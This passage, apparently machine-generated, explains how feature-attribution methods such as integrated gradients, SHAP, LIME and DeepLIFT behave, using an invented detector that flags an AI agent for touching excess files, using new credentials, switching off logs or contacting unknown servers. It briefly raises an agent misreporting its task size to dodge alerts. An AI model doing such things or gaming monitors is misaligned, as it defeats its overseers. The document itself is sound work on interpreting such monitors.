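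The logic holds if people read attributions as evidence of association. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) say they believe people typically do, but their experiments test attribution methods, not how people interpret them. They also concede that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging.

### What the methods do with a suppressor

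Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out by hand how the main attribution methods behave in the first of the two problems. In one case they plot, the noise in the two features has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier's weight on the noise feature is −1.01 times its weight on the informative feature, so ranking features by the size of their weights would put the noise feature first.

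| Method | What it computes | Result for the noise feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score along the feature | Its weight |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted near the input | Roughly proportional to its weight |
| Partial dependence plot | Average score at each value of the feature, ignoring its correlation with other features | A sloping line |
| SHAP, marginal version | Average effect over all orders of adding features, ignoring their correlation | Its weight times its value |
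| SHAP, conditional version | The same average, respecting their correlation | Not zero, and dependent on the other feature |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change to the input that flips the decision | Part of the change |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in error after setting the feature's weight to zero | About a quarter of the informative feature's result in the case above |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature's values | Also about a quarter |
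| M-plot | Average score among real cases with each value of the feature | A flat line at zero |
| FIRM | How much the M-plot's average varies | Zero |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with the score | Zero |

Pixel flipping and permutation importance assign importance to the noise feature, a suppressor, because the classifier performs worse without it. A test that removes features and measures the change in error would therefore confirm that the suppressor is important.

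Integrated gradients adds up the slopes on a path from a baseline to the input. For a linear score, it gives each feature its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. A suppressor therefore gets zero if its value is the same in both, even if other features differ, so Wilming and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they report a non-zero value whenever the baseline differs from the input. In the invented example, the suppressor would get zero if the baseline were another action on a 12-file task.

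The methods that give the suppressor zero all use information about how the features vary together in the data. Conditional SHAP uses this information too, but still gives the suppressor a nonzero value. Shapley values can also divide up the model's overall fit to the data instead of one score. The suppressor then gets zero if the calculation uses a single fitted model, but not if the analyst refits the model for every subset of features.

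In their other paper, Wilming and colleagues test the methods on logistic regressions trained to classify 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right corner was useful only for removing noise. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers then used the AUC to measure how well each method's attributions separated pixels with class signal from the rest. Over 100 datasets, LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6, not far above guessing, while activation patterns came close to 1. Permutation importance gave the lower left corner, which contained only signal, much less importance than the upper right.

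The researchers designed these images to contain strong suppressors, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Wilming and colleagues say the frequency is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Turning weights into patterns

Activation patterns come from brain research. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains that a model trained to read mental states from brain recordings may give large weights to sensors that pick up only noise. The paper mentions a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. A large weight on a sensor that only helps to cancel noise would mislead the surgeon.

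The remedy is to reverse the direction of the model. The weights describe how to compute the score from the features, while the pattern describes how the features change with the score. For a detector with a single score, each feature's pattern is

pattern = covariance of the feature with the score / variance of the score

The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the invented example, files touched and task size have a covariance of 48, because task size is the only part they share. If 1% of actions use a new credential, independently of the other features, the calculation is as follows:

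| Invented example | Coefficient | Covariance with the score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 0.5 | 0.5 × 64 − 0.5 × 48 = 8 | 2.0 |
| Files the task covers | −0.5 | 0.5 × 48 − 0.5 × 48 = 0 | 0 |
| New credential used | 2 | 2 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.02 | 0.005 |

The variance of the score is about 4, so on average an action whose score is one point higher touches two more files, belongs to a task of the same size, and is half a percentage point more likely to use a new credential. Task size does not differ on average because its two contributions cancel.

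They cancel only if the detector removes the noise completely. Suppose a penalty on large coefficients shrinks the coefficient on task size to −0.4 and leaves the others unchanged. The covariance of task size with the score becomes 0.5 × 48 − 0.4 × 48 = 4.8. An agent that touches exactly the files its task covers scores 3 points higher on a 40-file task than on a 10-file task. The pattern shows that the detector gives larger tasks higher anomaly scores, while the negative coefficient alone would suggest the opposite.

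Penalties and correlations between features can thus both change a pattern. Partly for these reasons, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies the method to brain recordings, uses only the size of each pattern, not its sign.

Patterns, like standardised coefficients, describe the whole record, so they explain a single alert poorly. The new credential has a tiny pattern value because it is rare, even though it added 2 points to the flagged action's score.

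### Patterns for neural networks

A neural network has no single weight for each feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) therefore proposes PatternLocal, which starts from a linear approximation of the network near the input, supplied by LIME or a similar method. PatternLocal then calculates how each feature varies with the approximation's output across real training examples, giving more weight to examples close to the input. The result is a pattern for one decision, with a penalty to keep the pattern stable when there are few nearby examples.

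Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The model sees three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d

The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier multiplies (x₁ − x₃) by (x₂ + x₃), which recovers s₁ × s₂. The slopes w₁, w₂ and w₃ of this product always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) times the variance of d, so it is also zero. x₃ therefore gets a pattern of zero, while LIME and gradients generally give it a nonzero weight. The proof assumes that the features have the same covariance near the input as in the whole dataset, which may not hold in a small neighbourhood.

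This example also shows a gap in the statistical association property. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is related to the label on its own, because the sign of one signal gives no information about the label without the sign of the other. Read literally, the property would rule out giving importance to any of the three features, even though x₁ and x₂ together contain all the available information about the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that features informative only in combination need a different definition.

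PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the two non-linear tasks in a benchmark of 40,000 artificial images, where a network has to recognise shapes in noise. But simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the network at all, did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated.

PatternLocal did less well on a dataset of 7,500 brain scan images with artificial lesions. The researchers measured how far the attributed importance would have to move to match the true lesions, with 0 as a perfect match. PatternLocal scored 0.166, barely better than LIME (0.171) and clearly worse than integrated gradients (0.101). It took the lead only when the researchers kept just the regions with importance above 0.9, scoring 0.102 against 0.166 for integrated gradients and 0.196 for LIME. They consider this more realistic because people tend to look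 at the strongest regions. Even then, 83% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions on average, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, although the figure for integrated gradients varied greatly from image to image.

The researchers also tuned the methods' settings against the known answers on a separate set of images. Some of the competing methods had no settings to tune, and a company with a real detector has no known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs enough representative training examples near the input, which a flagged action may not have.

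### True to the model or true to the data

Defenders of coefficients can reply that task size does affect the score. If someone edits the record of the flagged action to say that the task covers 20 files instead of 12, the score falls from 2 to −2 and the alert disappears, although the agent did the same thing. A company worried that an agent might exaggerate the size of its task needs to know about the coefficient of −0.5, which a pattern value of zero would not show.

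Haufe and colleagues point out that in their second problem, by contrast, changing the suppressor itself doesn't change the output, because the other feature changes with it. If the task actually grew to 20 files and the agent still touched 12 more than it should, it would touch 32 files and the score would still be 2. The coefficient correctly gives the change in score when only the recorded task size changes, and the pattern correctly shows that larger tasks don't get higher scores.

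A pattern can also give a nonzero value to a feature that the detector doesn't use. Suppose the company records how many folders the agent opens, which rises by one for every four excess files. The detector gives this count a coefficient of zero, so changing it would not affect any alert. But its covariance with the score is 0.25 × 0.5 × 16 = 2, so its pattern value is about 0.5.

A similar dispute concerns Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the score over all orders of adding features. The disagreement is about what values to give the features not yet added. "Interventional" Shapley values fill them in without regard to the known features, while "observational" ones use values that are likely given the known features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional values are true to the model, observational values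 are true to the data, and the right choice depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

For a linear score, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Suppose the average task covers 10 files and the average excess is zero. In the flagged action, the interventional value is 0.5 × (24 − 10) = 7 for files touched and −0.5 × (12 − 10) = −1 for task size.

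The observational values are very different. Knowing only that the task covers 12 files doesn't change the expected score. Knowing only that the agent touched 24 files, 14 more than average, suggests an excess of 3.5, a quarter of the 14, which raises the expected score by 1.75. Then learning the task size shows that the excess is actually 12, which raises the score by another 4.25. The value for task size is therefore the average of 0 and 4.25, or about 2.1.

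| Invented flagged action | Interventional | Observational | In causal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 7 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Files the task covers | −1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| New credential used | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total above the average score | 8 | 8 | 8 |

So the two versions differ even on whether task size made the action more or less suspicious, and neither gives it zero credit. The last column uses an idea discussed in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), where credit also depends on which features influence which. Task size affects how many files the agent touches, not the other way around. Adding task size first, because it is the cause, gives it no credit. This requires knowing the causal order, which is easy to work out for these two features but not for hundreds.

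Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Observational Shapley values gave some importance to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it is correlated with the features that were. Critics consider this a flaw because they want a feature that the model does not use to get zero importance. Chen and colleagues point out that it can also help detect when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

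Their next example is a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they ranked by interventional Shapley values. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear score a feature's interventional value is exactly the change produced by replacing it with its average. The result still confirms that interventional values suit someone who wants to know which inputs to change to get a different decision from the model.

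The observational ranking did better in an experiment on gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso. Observational values gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had ignored, so they recovered more of the true causes. A penalty combining lasso and ridge helped in a similar way, because the model itself then spread its weight among correlated genes.

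A reviewer of the invented alert can use coefficients and interventional Shapley values to see how the detector computed its score. Patterns are a better guide to which features are associated with anomalies, but they describe the detector's scores and don't replace a comparison of anomaly rates in the labelled data. None of these numbers can establish why the agent acted as it did. Observational Shapley values are harder to interpret because they depend on both the detector's arithmetic and the associations between features.

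Wilming and colleagues suggest reporting only features that both influence the model and are associated with the target. In the invented alert, this would remove the folder count, which the detector ignores, but it would also remove task size. The reviewer would see that the agent touched 24 files but not that its task covered only 12, which is why 24 is suspicious. Replacing both features with the excess keeps the score the same and shows the reviewer that the agent touched 12 more files than its task covered. The company can do this only if it knows that the two features belong together.

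## Dividing one alert's score among its features

An attribution for a single alert compares its score with the score of a baseline action. In the invented example, the flagged action scores 2 and the baseline, a typical action, scores −6, leaving 8 points to divide among the features. A different baseline would give different numbers. In a logistic regression, each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its baseline value, which gives 7 for files touched, −1 for task size and 2 for the new credential. These match the interventional Shapley values in the previous section because the typical action is close to average. The contributions add up to exactly 8 points, a property known as completeness.

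For a single alert, contributions are more informative than coefficients. The credential has the largest coefficient, but the files contribute more because the agent touched 14 more of them than in the typical action. *ACE* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example from computer security, in which a feature with a weight of only 0.01 adds 10 points to a score of 50 because its value is 1,000. Attackers can push a feature far outside its usual range, so a small weight doesn't make a feature safe to ignore.

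ACE then suppresses negative contributions, on the grounds that they can't cause an anomaly. In the flagged action, the coefficients times the raw values are 12 for files touched, −6 for task size and 2 for the credential. ACE's formula would turn these into about 85% for files touched, 15% for the credential and almost nothing for task size. The reviewer would not learn that task size had lowered the score.

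The size of a contribution doesn't show whether the alert depended on it. The credential accounts for only 2 of the 8 points, but without it the score would be 0, which is not above the threshold.

Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give 7, −1 and 2 here if they use the typical action as the baseline. A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so it doesn't matter where a method measures it. Each feature also adds the same amount to the score regardless of the order in which the features are added.

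This agreement holds for the score but not for the probability, because the sigmoid is curved. The probability rises by 88 percentage points between the two actions. Integrated gradients divide this rise into 77 points for files touched, −11 for task size and 22 for the credential, while Shapley values give 77, −6 and 17. Two tools can therefore give different attributions for the same logistic regression, and attributions of the score can't be compared directly with attributions of the probability.

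### Two signs, either of which is enough

In a neural network, the score itself is a nonlinear function of the features. A second invented detector has two yes-or-no warning signs, where a is 1 if the agent has switched off a log and b is 1 if it has contacted an unknown server.

score = −6 + 8 × (1 − max(0, 1 − a − b))

The function max(0, …) is the hidden unit from earlier, usually called a ReLU. The score is −6 with neither sign and 2 with one or both, so a second sign doesn't change the score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of the same shape to show where simple attribution methods fail.

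The simplest method is the gradient, which is the slope of the score when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline gives an attribution in points:

gradient × difference = (slope of the score along the feature) × (flagged value − baseline value)

Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all the slopes in one pass through the network. With both signs present, 1 − a − b is −1, so the hidden unit stays at zero if either sign changes slightly. The score is then saturated, meaning that these slight changes don't affect it. Both slopes are therefore zero, and so are both attributions, although the score is 8 points above the baseline.

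Gradient-based attributions can also be much larger than the output they explain. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that computes max(0, x − 10), where x could be the number of megabytes copied. At 10.1 megabytes the unit outputs only 0.1, but gradient × input, the version with a baseline of zero, assigns 10.1 to the megabytes and −10 to the constant. Just below 10 megabytes, it assigns zero to both.

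Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and measures how far the score falls:

occlusion = score − score with that feature at its baseline value

Removing one feature at a time requires no access to the network's internals and takes only M + 1 evaluations for M features. But if both signs are present, removing either one leaves the score at 2, so both get zero again. If an alert instead required both signs, removing either would lower the score by all 8 points, and the attributions would add up to 16. Removing features in groups catches some of these cases, but the attributions then depend on the choice of groups. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of an image with grey patches and found that only large patches brought out the main subject.

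Occlusion's zero correctly indicates that the alert would still have occurred without that sign, but it does not mean that the sign played no part.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient at the flagged action misses whatever happened on the way there. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, average the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the flagged action:

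integrated gradient = (flagged value − baseline value) × (average slope along the line)

In the two-sign detector, a and b rise together from 0 to 1 along the line. The slope for each sign is 8 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, because 1 − a − b reaches zero at the midpoint. The average slope is 4, so each sign gets 4 points, which add up to the full 8.

The method needs a baseline and access to the network's slopes. In practice, a program averages the slopes at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

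One weakness is that the line passes through actions that can't occur, such as half a switched-off log. The network never saw such inputs in training, but its behaviour there affects the result. Suppose another network computes

score = −6 + 8 × (1 − max(0, 1 − 2a − b))

It gives every possible action the same score as the original detector. But along the line, the slopes are 16 for a and 8 for b until both signs reach one third, and zero after that, so integrated gradients give 5.3 to a and 2.7 to b. The reviewer would conclude that the switched-off log mattered twice as much, although the two signs have the same effect on the score of any real action.

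The line can also run along a bend in the score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that max(a, b) has no defined slope for either input where a = b. A detector with the score −6 + 8 × max(a, b) again matches the original on every real action, but the integral doesn't exist. Software would still return an answer. If it computes max(a, b) as b + max(0, a − b) and treats the slope of max(0, …) at zero as zero, it gives all 8 points to b.

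### LIME

LIME fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour around the flagged action. It needs only the detector's outputs, so it works on any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that, for a detector, comes to this:

1. Create variants of the flagged action by switching off random sets of features.
2. Run the detector on each variant.
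3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the flagged action, such as e^(−distance² / width²).
4. Select a small number of features with a lasso.
5. Fit a linear model to the detector's outputs by weighted least squares, and report its coefficients.

The last step minimises

sum over variants of: weight × (detector's output − linear model's output)²

A program can switch off a feature of an action by resetting it to its baseline value, much as it switches off a word in a text by deleting it. The coefficients are then already in points of the alert's score. If the program instead makes small changes to the raw numbers, as ACE does, the coefficients are slopes, and it still has to multiply each one by the feature's value or by that value's distance from the baseline.

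The two-sign detector has only four variants to fit. Three score 2, and the one with neither sign scores −6. If all four have equal weight, the fitted coefficient on a is the average score with a minus the average score without it, or 2 − (−2) = 4. The coefficient on b is also 4 by the same calculation.

Now suppose that each switched-off sign multiplies a variant's weight by q. The coefficient on each sign is then

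coefficient = 8q / (1 + q)

This is 4 for q = 1, 2 for q = 1/3 and about 0.7 for q = 1/10. It approaches zero, the value that gradients and occlusion give, as the fit concentrates on the flagged action. Whether LIME assigns these signs much importance therefore depends largely on the width of the neighbourhood, and the alert provides no basis for choosing that width.

A linear model can't reproduce the detector's non-linear score either. If the variants are weighted equally, the linear model's score is −4 + 4a + 4b, which predicts 4 for the flagged action instead of 2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if a model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants and showing the result to the user. If the user asks for only one feature, LIME has to name one of the two signs and leave out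 the other, although they are interchangeable.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For an alert, the members are the features. In each order, the features start at their baseline values and switch to their flagged values one at a time.

In the two-sign detector, whichever sign comes first raises the score by 8, and the other adds nothing. Each sign comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets the average of 8 and 0, which is 4.

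Features that came earlier in an order matter only as a set, so the average can also be a sum over sets:

Shapley value of i = sum over sets S without i of: [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [score(S and i) − score(S)]

Here M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and score(S) is the score with the features in S at their flagged values and the rest at their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

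An exact calculation requires scoring every subset of the M features, which takes 2^M evaluations. The Pittsburgh models have at most 15 groups of features, so treating each group as one feature would require at most 32,768 evaluations. Thirty features would require more than a billion.

KernelSHAP makes the calculation cheaper by turning it into a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that LIME's least-squares fit gives exact Shapley values if it drops the limit on complexity and gives a combination with k features switched on the weight

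weight = (M − 1) / (C × k × (M − k))

where C is the number of combinations that have k features on. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, which forces the linear model to match the detector exactly at the flagged action and at the baseline. With ten features, a combination with one feature on has a weight of 0.1, as does one with nine on, while a combination with five on has 0.0014. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as more features are switched off.

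In the two-sign detector, the linear model must score −6 with neither sign and 2 with both, so its coefficients must add up to 8. The two single-sign combinations have equal weight and the same detector score, so each coefficient is 4. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies the exact match at the explained input as an important difference between SHAP and the original LIME. The match doesn't extend to other inputs. For a single sign, the linear model predicts −2, but the detector scores 2.

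When there are many features, KernelSHAP evaluates only a random sample of their combinations. Grouping features also reduces the computation. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) does this with old events in an account's history.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values observationally, but KernelSHAP assumes the features are independent and so computes the interventional version. It can therefore run the detector on unrealistic combinations of feature values, such as 24 files touched in a task that covers only two. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that inputs unlike anything in the training data could distort the attributions.

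### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one sent:

relevance of i = sum over units j of: (amount i sent to j / total input to j) × relevance of j

The amount sent is the unit's value times the weight of the connection. The total includes the unit's constant. ε-LRP, the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, also adds a small number to keep the total away from zero.

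The two-sign detector's score is 2 − 8h, where h is the hidden unit's output. When both signs are present, h is zero, so the whole score of 2 comes from the constant and both signs get zero attribution. Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP is the same as gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, so ε-LRP also fails when the score is saturated.

ε-LRP does worse with some other kinds of unit. It uses a unit's output divided by its input, where a gradient would use the slope. A sigmoid unit with an input of 0.01 has an output of about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is only about 0.25. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments with such units, ε-LRP concentrated the attributions on a few features, and the attributions were not meaningful.

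DeepLIFT passes back differences from a baseline instead. Its basic rule, the Rescale rule, replaces each unit's slope with the ratio

multiplier = change in the unit's output / change in its input

In the two-sign detector, the input to the hidden unit h falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. Each sign lowers h's input by 1, and the score falls by 8 for each increase of 1 in h's output. Each sign therefore gets 1 × (−1) × 0.5 × (−8) = 4.

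DeepLIFT takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, so it needs much less computation than averaging over many points or sets of features. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially in simple models. But DeepLIFT failed in recurrent networks that multiply units together, where its attributions no longer added up to the change in score. Detectors that read trajectories often use such networks.

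DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient × input sometimes give the same scores. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) mentions two conditions for this, a baseline of zero and units that output zero for an input of zero. The two-sign detector meets both conditions, but DeepLIFT gives 4 where the other two give 0, because the hidden unit contains a constant 1. Ancona and colleagues' proof that DeepLIFT matches ε-LRP requires a network without such constants.

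DeepLIFT's results can also depend on how a network carries out its calculation. These two formulas have the same value for every x and y:

max(0, max(0, x) − 1 − max(0, y))
max(0, max(0, x − 1) − max(0, y))

For x = 3 and y = 1, with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 to x and −0.5 to y with the first formula, but 2 and −1 with the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 with both. Two training runs could therefore produce detectors that give the same score on every input but have different DeepLIFT attributions.

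The table compares the methods on an action with both signs.

| Method | Access | Baseline | Cost for M features | Value for each sign | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference | Internals | Yes | One pass back | 0 | Misses features when the score is saturated |
| Occlusion | Outputs | Yes | M + 1 evaluations | 0 | Misses features that can replace each other, double-counts ones that need each other |
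| Integrated gradients | Internals | Yes | Often 20 to 300 gradients | 4 | Depends on inputs between the baseline and the action |
| LIME | Outputs | A value for "off" | Often thousands of evaluations | Up to 4 | Depends on the width of the neighbourhood |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | Yes | 2^M evaluations | 4 | Uses unrealistic combinations |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | Yes | As many evaluations as the user chooses | 4 | The same, plus sampling error |
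| ε-LRP | Internals | Implicitly zero | One pass back | 0 | Misses features when the score is saturated, unstable with sigmoid units |
| DeepLIFT | Internals | Yes | Two runs, one pass back | 4 | Depends on how the network is built |

Each alert takes computing time to explain, and how much this matters depends on the detector. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 variants of the input, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

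### Measuring approximation error

Vidal and Ferry (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that explanations computed after the fact can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. Instability is the easiest of these to measure, but the right way to check for it depends on the explanation method.

Integrated gradients attributions should add up to the change in score, a property called completeness, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the two and using more points if the gap is too large. Suppose a program divides the two-sign detector's line into 20 steps and measures the slope at the end of each. Only nine of these points come before the bend, so each sign gets 8 × 9/20 = 3.6. The total is 7.2 instead of 8, a gap of 10%. With 100 steps, the total is 7.84. Measuring at the middle of each of the 20 steps gives exactly 8,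 because ten points then fall on each side of the bend.

A small gap is necessary for accurate attributions but doesn't guarantee them, because an error of +1 in one feature's attribution can cancel an error of −1 in another's. A better test is to double the number of steps and check how much each attribution changes.

Checking completeness doesn't reveal sampling error in Shapley values. A common approximation averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. In the two-sign detector, each order gives 8 to one sign and 0 to the other, so the total is 8 however unevenly the sample divides it. The standard error of each sign's value after n orders is 4/√n, or 0.4 after 100 orders. Two interchangeable signs could then easily get 4.4 and 3.6 instead of 4 each, and reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take 1,600 orders. A completeness check also misses sampling error in KernelSHAP,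 which forces the total to be correct.

The remedy is to check how much the results vary. With random orders, the program can calculate the standard error from the spread of a feature's changes across orders. With KernelSHAP or LIME, it can repeat the calculation with new random samples. A ranking of features deserves little confidence if it changes from run to run. Pairing each random order with its reverse often reduces the error, and eliminates it for the two-sign detector.

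Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant variants have little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. The two-sign detector suggests that both claims can be right. With equal weights and N random variants, the standard error of each coefficient is about 4/√N, which is only 0.06 for 5,000 variants. But changing q from 1 to 1/3 moves the coefficient from 4 to 2, and repeated runs with the same q wouldn't reveal this.

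A linear score has none of this sampling error. Every order of the features gives the same contributions, and LIME recovers them from any sample varied enough to determine the coefficients, provided it keeps all the features and applies no penalty. Sampling error in these methods therefore shows that one feature's effect depends on the others.

### What the axioms establish

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real neural network, so some researchers specify properties, called axioms, that any good attribution method should have.

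| Axiom | What it requires | A method that can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline | Occlusion |
| Sensitivity | If only one feature differs from the baseline and the score changes, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | Gradient |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets zero | Observational Shapley values |
| Symmetry | Features that can swap places without changing the score, and have equal values in the action and in the baseline, get equal attributions | LIME limited to one feature |
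| Linearity | Adding two detectors' scores together adds their attributions | LIME, when it selects a few features |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | DeepLIFT |

Some of these axioms are clearly useful in practice. Without implementation invariance, for instance, retraining could change an alert's explanation even though the detector's behaviour stayed the same. The stronger claim is that a list of axioms leaves only one method.

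According to Lundberg and Lee, among explanations that are linear in which features are switched on, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The explanation must match the detector's score for the input being explained, and missing features must get zero attribution. The third requirement, consistency, is that if the detector changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the score as before in every combination of features, its attribution must not fall.

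Integrated gradients violate consistency. The network with 2a and the original two-sign detector give the same score to every combination of signs, so consistency requires equal attributions, but integrated gradients give 5.3 and 2.7 for the first and 4 and 4 for the second. This is a fault for a feature such as a switched-off log, where values between 0 and 1 mean nothing. It may not be one for the number of files touched, since an agent can touch any number between 10 and 24.

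Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar claim for integrated gradients. They argue that the only methods with completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy property are those that add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input, and that only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. They note that Shapley values also meet these conditions if a method may average over several paths, since each order of switching features on is a path that changes one feature at a time.

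Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that both steps of this argument are faulty. Earlier work had found counterexamples to each. One counterexample to the second step is a method that takes the straight line whenever two features have equal values and equal baselines, and a different path otherwise. This method satisfies symmetry, because the axiom applies only in the first case, but it isn't integrated gradients.

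Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument with additional axioms. One version considers only methods that use a single path along which no feature reverses direction. It requires symmetry and also that attributions stay the same when a feature is converted to another unit, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Another version requires proportionality, meaning that each feature's share is proportional to its value when the baseline is zero and the score depends only on the sum of the features. They admit that proportionality seems more natural for dividing a return among investors than for explaining a model.

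Integrated gradients and Shapley values are each the only method that satisfies a particular list of axioms, but the lists differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two features, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attribute the whole score of 1 to the smaller feature, because only that feature determines the score along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each feature, because neither raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to attribute everything to the smaller feature. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also does this, and they designed a second rule, RevealCancel, partly to avoid it.

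Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example that favours integrated gradients. Suppose a score is x^100 × y, both features equal 2, and the baseline is zero for both. Shapley values divide the score equally, while integrated gradients attribute 100/101 of it to x. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal division naive because the formula multiplies by x a hundred times. But setting either feature to zero would remove the whole score, which is a reason to treat the features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also think it unlikely that there is a single best method.

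The theorems also can't determine what the company should compare an alert with. Lundberg and Lee's result applies to a fixed rule for what happens when a feature is missing, and the theorems about integrated gradients apply to a fixed baseline.

Even with an agreed baseline, an attribution that satisfies every axiom in the table can leave out what a reviewer needs to know. Consider three invented detectors with the same two signs:

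| Invented detector | Score with neither sign | Score with one | Score with both | Attribution to each sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign is enough: −6 + 8 × (1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)) | −6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Each sign adds 4: −6 + 4a + 4b | −6 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both signs are necessary: −6 + 8 × max(0, a + b − 1) | −6 | −6 | 2 | 4 |

When both signs are present, Shapley values and integrated gradients give 4 points to each sign in all three cases. Completeness requires the two attributions to add up to 8, and symmetry requires them to be equal because the two features are interchangeable.

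Suppose the reviewer learns that an administrator switched off the log for maintenance. The first detector would have raised an alert even with the log on, because contact with the unknown server is enough by itself. The other two would not have. The attributions are the same for all three detectors, so they can't help the reviewer decide whether the alert still stands. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network. The reviewer would do better to run the detector again with the log switched on and look at the new score.

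## Choosing what the alert is compared with

The axioms do not specify a baseline, and even baselines with the same score can give different attributions. In the invented example, the flagged action touched 24 files with a new credential on a 12-file task, and scored 2. Every baseline in the table scores −6, so each attribution divides a difference of 8 points among the features.

| Invented baseline | Files touched, task size, credential | Points for files touched | Points for task size | Points for credential |
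|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical action | 10, 10, 0 | 7 | −1 | 2 |
| All features at zero | 0, 0, 0 | 12 | −6 | 2 |
| Normal action on a task of the same size | 12, 12, 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

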